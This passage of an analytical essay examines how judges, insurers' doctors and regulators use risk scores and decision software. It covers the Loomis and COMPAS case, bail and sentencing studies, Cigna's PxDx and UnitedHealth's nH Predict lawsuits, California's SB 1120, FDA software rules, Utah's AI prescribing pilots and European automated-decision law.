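The limits are hard to apply even for a judge who wants to obey them. The court allows judges to use a low score to divert an offender who would otherwise go to prison. But a judge who does this is using the score to decide whether the offender goes to prison, which the court forbids. The justices may have meant that a score can help an offender but not hurt him, though they also let judges use it to assess whether he can live safely in the community, and a high score could count against him there.

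The word "determinative" is harder to interpret. Suppose a judge sends an offender to prison if the reasons for doing so add up to at least ten points. She gives him five for the crime, four for his record and two for a high risk score, for a total of eleven, so he goes to prison. Without the risk score, he would have had nine and received probation. The risk score changed the result even though she gave it the least weight.

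If the court meant that a score may never change the result, there is little point in giving scores to judges. If it meant only that a score can't be the sole reason for a sentence, almost any judge can comply by citing the crime and, usually, the defendant's record. The duty to name independent factors doesn't settle which it meant. In a borderline case, the same crime and record could support either prison or probation, so a score could still change the result.

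Judge Horne later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. He may well have been right, but he said it when Loomis was already challenging the sentence, and he couldn't repeat the sentencing without having seen the chart. Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that Horne had relied on something improper, and he couldn't observe Horne's reasoning either.

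Two justices tried to make the rule clearer. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, which she defined as depending on it. This raises the same difficulty, since a judge depends on the score whenever it changes the decision. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would at least give an appeal court something to check, but it would be demanding for a trial judge. Abrahamson said that her court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

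In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) argue that the court may have wronged Loomis even if the score added nothing to his sentence. They think respect for him required letting him understand how the state assessed him, so that he could use that knowledge to make his case. This is a good objection to a secret formula but a much weaker one to the PSA, whose factors are public. It would apply equally to a judge who relied on a secret report by a human expert.

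### Virginia's cut-off

Data on many sentences can show whether risk scores affect sentencing in general, even though a transcript can't show whether a score changed one person's sentence. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended an alternative to incarceration for offenders who scored below a cut-off.

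Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore changed some offenders' sentences, even though judges followed it for fewer than half of those it favoured.

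Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders eligible for scoring with ineligible ones, before and after the change. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, and overall incarceration stayed the same. If judges had become better at identifying dangerous offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

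Part of the explanation is that judges were often lenient to young offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises a risk score. But courts have long treated it as a reason for a milder sentence, because young people seem less to blame. In simulations, following every recommendation would have raised the incarceration rate of young offenders by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual relative increase was 4 points.

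These judges may have predicted reoffending well and decided that other things mattered too. Similarly, the Wisconsin Supreme Court listed deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution among the purposes of a sentence, and COMPAS doesn't measure what a defendant deserves.

Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the sentences recommended by the state's guidelines, but sentences for this group fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically. Judges can face public anger if someone they release reoffends, but they usually hear nothing more if they imprison someone harmless. A low score gives them a second opinion to cite in defense of a lenient sentence.

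### A new recommendation for the same risk in Kentucky

More direct evidence for this idea comes from Kentucky, where bail judges already knew each defendant's predicted risk. From June 2011 they also received an explicit recommendation to be lenient, only if the defendant's score was below a cut-off. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, although it gave judges no new information about the defendant. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they had followed official advice. The study is a working paper, which Albright listed in December 2025 as awaiting resubmission to a journal.

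A recommendation can therefore change a decision without giving anyone better information. Under the Loomis rule, a score is one more fact for the judge to weigh, but it also changes what happens to her if she is wrong.

Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions in Kentucky before and after a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of them. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the tool had little or no overall effect on incarceration, and judges varied greatly in how often they followed it. Albright's result is compatible with this, because it concerns marginal cases and a lenient bail decision doesn't always get someone out of jail.

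The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), traced part of the problem to judges' overrides. Judges were more likely to reject a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar, moderate risk, so in these cases their freedom to disagree caused some of the unfairness.

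Kentucky also had a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that it cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The comparison with the risk scores isn't exact, since the programme covered only minor cases, but a state that wants fewer people in jail may achieve more with a rule than with advice that judges can ignore.

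### Two randomised trials

Comparisons before and after a new law can mislead because other things change at the same time. Researchers including Kosuke Imai and James Greiner instead ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, explains that court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but whether the judge received it was essentially random. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that the assignment period lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

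*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without depositing money. Imai and colleagues have since reported a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The Utah judges decided without a hearing, based on the charges, a police officer's short sworn statement and any criminal records they looked up.

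The table gives shares of all cases in each group. The figures for agreement in Utah follow from the other two rows.

| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge required cash bail against a recommendation to release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
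| Judge released against a harsher recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation three-quarters of the time when the judge saw it (the second column) and 70 per cent of the time when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points, and by about the same amount in Utah, where agreement was much lower. An agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of influence unless we know how often the person would have agreed anyway.

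The disagreements also went in opposite directions. The recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge in Dane County, but the judges in Utah were far harsher than the recommendations. Where the PSA recommendation was release, the Utah judges required cash bail in about four-fifths of cases when they had not seen it and in 72 per cent when they had.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that receiving the PSA did not significantly change how often the Dane County judge made the wrong choice. They counted it as wrong to require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or to release someone who wouldn't. They also estimated that following every recommendation automatically would have led to worse results than the judge's for missed court dates and violent crime, and to more people facing bail unnecessarily.

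### Counting mistakes nobody can see

It is hard to count how often judges jail defendants unnecessarily, because a judge can find out whether a defendant would offend on release only by releasing him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that knows which of its borrowers repaid but has no repayment records for people it turned down.

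Cash bail adds a complication, because some defendants pay it and go home. If one of them then turns up for trial, he might have come anyway or only to get his money back.

A randomised trial can show whether one group of decisions contained more mistakes than another, though not what any particular defendant would have done. For example, it could compare 1,000 cases that judges decide without a score with 1,000 similar cases that they decide with one.

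| | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants required to pay bail | 300 | 250 | −50 |
| Defendants released without bail who then offend | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Defendants required to pay bail unnecessarily | Unknown | Unknown | −40 |

Because judges received the score at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without bail. In the second group, ten more of those people went free, so ten fewer of them had to pay bail. Bail decisions fell by 50 altogether, and the other 40 must have been people who would have stayed out of trouble. In general,

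change in unnecessary bail = change in bail decisions + change in offences by people released without bail.

Here the score would prevent 40 unnecessary bail decisions but lead to ten more releases that ended in an offence. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the trial can't settle that. In Utah, Imai and colleagues found that the more harm they attributed to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better.

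A tool that would replace the judge is harder to evaluate. If it would release people whom every judge in the trial detained, researchers can calculate only the best and worst possible results, because nobody has observed how those people behave when released. Other studies compare strict judges with lenient ones who receive similar cases, since the lenient judges release some of the people whom the strict ones would have jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one such study, by Kleinberg and colleagues, which simulated replacing bail judges' decisions with an algorithm's and found that this could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent. No court has achieved a reduction close to this by giving judges advice.

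Even a perfect prediction of what a defendant would do if released wouldn't tell the judge whether bail would help. Two defendants may be equally likely to miss court, but only one of them would come if his money were at stake. Imai and colleagues therefore propose scores that also estimate what would happen under the alternative decision, although they haven't built one.

### When judges overrule the score

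Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override the scores. They see no evidence that judges generally rely on them too much. They chose the studies they reviewed through targeted rather than exhaustive searches, and most of the research comes from the United States. They also describe an earlier analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending but rated more than half of the studies as at serious risk of bias.

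Their conclusion is convincing about averages, but an average can hide effects on individuals. In Virginia, some people got shorter sentences and others got longer ones, which left total incarceration unchanged. Someone just above the cut-off could be much worse off because of the score, even if it had no overall effect.

The Dane County judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of cases, which shows that these recommendations are not in effect decisions. Polish job centre clerks, by contrast, almost never changed the software's result. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Most of their overrides were no better than random choices.

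The other judges did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who put the sample at 62 judges, report that the successful ones were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Both groups considered details of the individual case beyond the score, as supporters of individual justice would want, but only the successful judges found information that helped.

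In Dane County, by contrast, following the PSA automatically would have produced more mistakes than the judge made. The studies differed in their tools, courts and measures of error, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for every judge. A court would need something like the Dane County trial to learn whether a score helps its own judges.

Fairness also has to be measured separately. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Judges could do this because they were free to depart from the score's recommendation, the same discretion they used to spare young offenders.

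## Medical decisions: denials signed by doctors and prescriptions issued by software

A judge who receives a risk score can also read the defendant's file, but doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reportedly refused hundreds of thousands of claims without opening the patients' files. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the signatures mattered legally even if the doctors added nothing to the decisions. In Utah, software has begun to issue prescriptions that no doctor has signed.

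### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Cigna's process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, worked out how it works from internal documents and interviews with former staff.

1. A patient has a test or treatment, and her doctor sends Cigna a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of conditions that justify the procedure.
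3. If it isn't, the claim joins a batch for one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors employed to review claims.
4. The director signs the whole batch electronically, and the patient receives a letter with the director's name on it.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

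One of her refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had needed a $350 blood test for vitamin D. It found a deficiency, but Cigna said the test hadn't been medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

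Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It says it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. The Cigna Group adds on its website that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a further statement that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal.

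Comparing codes with a list is a very simple algorithm. That partly helps Cigna, since one could argue that the doctors who wrote the list had made the medical judgment in advance, much as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit. If Cigna's letters had said only that two codes didn't match and invited a correction, they wouldn't have needed a doctor's signature. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, automatically blocks wrongly coded claims without rejecting them on medical grounds. But van Terheyden's letter said his test was unnecessary, which is a judgment about a patient, and the signature implied that a doctor had made it.

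The process also changed which claims Cigna refused. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. The expense of human review had therefore protected patients with small claims, whether or not the reviewers were good at catching errors. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

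### A director who pushes the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance documents promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued it had kept this promise because its doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna couldn't reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

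Drozd also considered a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. He thought a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision. He was deciding whether the case could continue, so he assumed the patients' account was true. He didn't say how long a doctor would need.

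Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, couldn't sue over PxDx itself. Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their claims, and they had no evidence to rebut this. Patients seldom know how an insurer decided to deny a claim, so they may challenge the wrong process.

The two sides are still gathering evidence, and the court has yet to decide whether the patients can sue as a group. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in which the two sides proposed new deadlines. The patients would file their arguments for a group action on 29 October 2026, and Cigna would respond in January 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

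### A prediction that decides when to ask

The dispute over UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, is harder because the company says that the tool never denies coverage and that the doctors who do deny it don't rely on the tool. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. When an elderly patient leaves hospital for a nursing home to recover, nH Predict estimates how long she will need to stay. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), it does this by comparing her with about six million earlier patients.

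UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve more days in the nursing home but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the case.

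Even if all of that is true, the tool could affect who loses coverage by influencing when reviews take place, since each review is an opportunity to refuse coverage. Suppose physicians wrongly end coverage in 5 per cent of reviews. A patient reviewed once during her recovery has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly losing coverage. If the tool predicts a quick recovery and she is reviewed four times, the chance is about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴), although the physicians are equally careful each time and may never see the prediction. UnitedHealth says that coordinators schedule reviews using their own clinical judgment, so the size of any effect depends on how often they depart from the tool's dates.

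Reporters at the medical news site STAT found evidence that they weren't very free to do so. The company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the tool projected, and narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. STAT's summary of its series, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes this as an overall target and says employees risked dismissal if they didn't follow the predictions closely. A case manager could keep one patient longer if others left early, but she would then have a reason to look for patients to send home.

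The 16.6-day prediction comes from a real case. Ross and Herman report that a naviHealth medical director cited it when asserting that a woman named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before she was refused further payment. A different insurer covered her, and a doctor can mention a number without relying on it. But the citation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the predictions don't go beyond the coordinators.

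The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure comes from the lawsuit that patients' families filed in Minnesota in 2023, and is the share of refusals reversed on appeal. Potter notes that, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is very little evidence of how many of the other 9,980 were wrong.

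### What the Minnesota court will decide

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the families argue that the software made them instead. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to produce documents about how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company rewarded its coordinators. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code.

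This seems right, because the code would show how the tool makes a prediction, but the families need to know what happened to employees who disregarded one. The court also mentioned a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company introduced the tool and the new reviewers together, so the increase can't show which was responsible.

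The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Neither the Minnesota nor the California court has yet decided what the insurers' doctors did.

Both cases rest largely on what the insurers promised. An insurer could try to avoid such claims by promising less, which is one reason to have a legal rule as well.

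### What a clinician must do besides sign

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A director who signed a batch of unopened files would therefore break the law even if every denial was correct. The Act covers software tools in general, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by saying that its tool isn't AI. The tool also may not base its result solely on data about a group.

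Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage and the health plans that large employers fund themselves, so SB 1120 wouldn't have protected most patients in the Minnesota case even if they had lived in California. The Act also sets no minimum time for a review. State regulators can inspect an insurer's software, but they would need the insurer's records of how doctors used it to find out whether anyone considered a patient's file.

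Medicare began its own experiment in January 2026 in six states. WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, applies to certain treatments that the agency running Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as some skin substitutes and knee operations. Technology companies use software to screen requests for payment. The software can support an approval, but only a suitably licensed clinician applying Medicare's coverage criteria can refuse a request. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work.

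| Source of the duty | Who may refuse | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's insurance documents, as Drozd read them | A medical director | Decide whether the care was necessary, not just approve the software's answer |
| UnitedHealth's insurance documents | Clinical staff and physicians | Decide on the basis of appropriate care and existing coverage |
| SB 1120 | A licensed, competent professional | Consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the history and the individual circumstances |
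| WISeR | A suitably licensed clinician | Apply Medicare's coverage criteria |

SB 1120 describes the reviewer's work most fully. WISeR specifies who must refuse and by what standard, but a company that profits from refusals chooses and pays that person. A well-qualified clinician may still judge independently in that position, but this would be easier to believe if the agency regularly had outside clinicians decide a sample of the refused requests without seeing the company's answer.

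Even a real review can be quick. Cigna's internal targets allowed doctors four minutes to review a request for advance approval of treatment, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by Physicians for a National Health Program. At that speed, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100. But at an assumed $150 an hour, four minutes of a doctor's time costs $10, so refusing a $135 claim would still save money. If the law had required the older, more expensive kind of review, Cigna would probably have paid many of these claims without looking at them.

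All these rules apply only to refusals. Software may approve any number of requests, because a wrong approval costs the insurer or the taxpayer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care or with a bill she can't afford. But when software prescribes a drug, an approval can injure the patient.

### Advice that a doctor can check

American law on medical devices does treat some advice as different in kind from a decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, which may mean that the maker must show it is safe and effective before selling it. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software has been exempt if it meets four conditions:

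- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient;
- it is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she needn't rely primarily on them.

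A program might recommend a lower dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys. If it shows only the dose, the doctor has to trust it, and the FDA may regulate the program as a device. The program may be exempt if it also shows the test result and guideline it used, because the doctor can then check both.

The last condition concerns what the software is designed to allow, not what doctors do with it. A doctor who accepts every dose without reading the guideline doesn't turn exempt software into a device. In the SCHUFA case on credit scores, by contrast, the EU court looked at how strongly lenders relied on the score. Under the FDA's approach, a company can know in advance how the law will treat its product, which a European credit agency often can't. But the approach protects patients only if doctors check the recommendations.

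In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recognises that doctors may not review the basis for a program's recommendation. It discusses automation bias, and does not exempt software for urgent decisions from medical device regulation because the doctor wouldn't have time for such a review. It says the makers of other software should explain in plain language what data the program uses, how it reaches its recommendations, how well it performed in testing and what its limits are.

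This works well for a published guideline but less well for a model trained on a million patients' records. The doctor can learn from such an explanation that the model is usually right for patients like hers, but she can't retrace how it reached this recommendation the way she could with the kidney test. This helps her decide how much to trust the model, but she would need evidence of her own to check its answer.

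In its 2026 revision, the FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, it expected exempt software to offer more than one option. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules merely because software gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This is sensible, because adding a bad option wouldn't make a doctor's choice any freer, but a single recommendation makes it more important that she can see the reasons for it.

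### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Software that prescribes without a professional can't use this exemption. Utah has nevertheless approved two pilots under a state programme that temporarily relaxes rules for particular AI products. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has to work with the agency that regulates the industry concerned to relax them.

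The first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure if a licensed professional has prescribed the drug before. Patients pay $4, and the software sends the renewal directly to a pharmacy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can act alone in that class. After that, a random sample of about 10 per cent of renewals gets a safety review.

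Counting each drug class separately is a good feature of this design, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence about diabetes drugs, which interact differently with other conditions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes prescription renewals as routine administrative work that slows clinics down. But Dinsmore, a law firm, says the main legal concern is that the software makes clinical judgments reserved for licensed professionals. Many renewals probably are routine, but a doctor may use one to ask about new symptoms or notice that a patient should have had a blood test. Whether the software does the same work depends on what it asks patients and when it sends them to a doctor.

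On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending suspension of the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the state later approved a more ambitious pilot.

That pilot, by Nolla Health, began in October 2026. Its software issues first prescriptions for acne, so it has to diagnose the patient as well as choose a treatment. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians' review loosens in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

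| Patients | What the physician does | If the physician is away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Nobody gets a prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Prescriptions go out unreviewed |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Prescriptions go out, and most would never have had a review |

### Between patient 100 and patient 101

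For patient 100, the software recommends a prescription, and the physician is what Baum and Laux call a gate. The same software issues the prescription for patient 101, and the physician can't veto it because she sees the case only after the decision.

How much protection patient 101 loses depends on how quickly a mistake does harm. If the software confuses acne with another skin condition, the wrong cream may do little damage before the physician reads the file and contacts the patient, but the physician's review comes too late if the cream causes an immediate allergic reaction. The pharmacist or the patient can still stop the prescription before treatment begins, but neither is in a good position to know that the diagnosis was wrong.

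The medical facts don't change at patient 101. The best justification for letting the software prescribe to her without a physician's approval is what the physician learned from reviewing the first 100 prescriptions. Those reviews protected the first 100 patients and also tested the software for everyone who came later. The number of patients is only a rough measure of what the physician learned. If the physician had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, a physician should approve patient 101's prescription too.

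Some of the arguments for a human decision are also weaker here than in court. Nobody is judging or punishing the patient, and she has chosen the service, presumably because it is cheap and quick. Role-reversibility, the idea that those who judge should be open to judgment themselves, has little relevance to a prescription for acne cream. The argument from individual justice has more force, because a doctor might notice something about the patient that the software's questions don't cover. But for a patient who would otherwise go without treatment, the realistic alternative to the software may be no individual attention.

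The legal change is greater. The physician who approved patient 100's prescription took responsibility for it. If she was careless, the patient could sue her for malpractice, and she couldn't easily excuse herself by blaming the software. No physician approved patient 101's prescription before she received it, so if it harmed her, she would naturally seek compensation from the company. A physician who later reviewed the case carelessly and let a harmful treatment continue might still be liable.

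Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla's parent company, Magic Health, relief from specified rules for twelve months. It states that the state doesn't endorse the technology, and that a user who suffers physical harm can still seek any remedy under laws the agreement doesn't waive. It doesn't settle how a court should judge the company. The court might ask whether a competent doctor would have prescribed the cream, as in a malpractice case, or whether the software was a defective product, and the choice of test might determine whether the patient wins.

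Removing the physician may at least make it clearer who is to blame. While she approves every prescription, the company can say that a qualified doctor checked each one, and she could take the blame for the software's errors, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After patient 500, most patients have only the company to sue, and it can't easily argue that someone else made the decision.

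Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement says federal law still applies. For the first 100 patients, Nolla might argue that its software only advises a physician. But if the software analyses photographs of skin, it fails the first condition of the FDA's exemption at every stage. From patient 101, no professional reviews its advice before it takes effect. Federal law also allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer them, and it isn't obvious that software operating under a state agreement is a licensed practitioner.

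### How much 100 patients can prove

The physician's early reviews can detect common errors but not rare ones. Suppose she finds no mistakes among the first n patients. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The value of p is about 3 per cent for 100 patients, 1.2 per cent for the 250 renewals that Doctronic's physician reviews in each drug class, and 0.6 per cent for 500 patients. Nolla could therefore make no mistakes with its first 100 patients even if its long-run error rate were one patient in 40. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among the first 100.

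These figures also assume that the physician catches every mistake, and automation bias may well lead her to miss some. If she catches half, finding no mistakes in 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of almost 6 per cent.

The weekly sample provides more evidence over time but protects few of the patients it is drawn from. In Doctronic's pilot, if 10 of 2,000 renewals were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would include one of the errors on average. That might be enough to reveal a fault that the company could correct for later patients, but the other nine patients would have to discover the mistake themselves.

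The main performance figure for either product predates the pilots. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that Doctronic said its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time. The company's figure measures agreement on treatment plans in general, not on renewals under Utah's rules. It doesn't show whether the software or the physician was right in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, or how serious those cases were.

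The pilots could produce better evidence. Utah's AI office says it wants data on real-world effects before making policy, and the staged reviews already require physicians to look at hundreds of cases. If the state published how many prescriptions physicians changed at each stage and how many patients needed further care, outsiders could judge whether the software was ready for the next stage.

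## Laws that cover only automated decisions and laws that also cover advice

The Utah company needs a physician to approve its first 100 acne prescriptions, but not the 101st. Similarly, many general laws on automated decisions apply only if no person makes the decision. Others apply if a tool influences the decision enough, and some apply if it helps an official at all. Discrimination law applies whether a person or an algorithm decides.

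Suppose a benefits agency uses software that compares each claimant with people in past cases and scores, from 0 to 100, how likely she is to be committing fraud. A caseworker receives the score with her file and decides whether to stop her payments. Depending on where she lives, and sometimes on how carefully the caseworker read her file, the claimant may have a right to know about the score, to get an explanation or to have a second review.

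### Laws that apply when no person decides

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. The decision must also involve no margin of assessment, which is an official's latitude in judging whether the legal conditions are met. An authority could therefore automate decisions on a fixed fee but not on a permit that it "may" grant. This fits the argument that individual attention matters most where the official has a choice.

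Social benefits come under a separate German code. Section 31a of its tenth book allows a fully automatic decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and suspected fraud would seem to be one. But a caseworker makes the decision here, so neither section restricts the fraud score. The two sections keep software from replacing officials who have discretion, but not from advising them. A German court can annul a decision if the official failed to use her discretion, but the claimant would have to show that the caseworker simply followed the score.

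In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, whereas UK law now permits them by default if the organisation provides the safeguards described in the first section, such as a chance to contest the result. The old restrictions now apply only to decisions based on sensitive data. They could affect a benefits agency, since a fraud score for disability claimants may well use health records.

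These safeguards apply to the claimant if the caseworker approves whatever the software suggests, but not if she studies the file and makes up her own mind. The regulator's draft guidance, described in the first section, sets out what counts as a real review, but the claimant can't see whether her case got one. The Act lets a government minister define meaningful involvement further. Sargeant and colleagues think it is unsettled whether a reviewer who nearly always agrees with a tool is meaningfully involved, and they recommend that organisations record how uncertain the tool was, whether the reviewer agreed and why.

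After the SCHUFA ruling, the fraud score might itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the caseworker draws strongly on it, even though that article also appears to cover only decisions made without a person. The agency would then need legislation that authorises the scoring and protects claimants.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may automate a decision. The new text would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would help an online lender more than a benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants. The proposal keeps the word "solely". The present text applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

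### How California narrowed its rules

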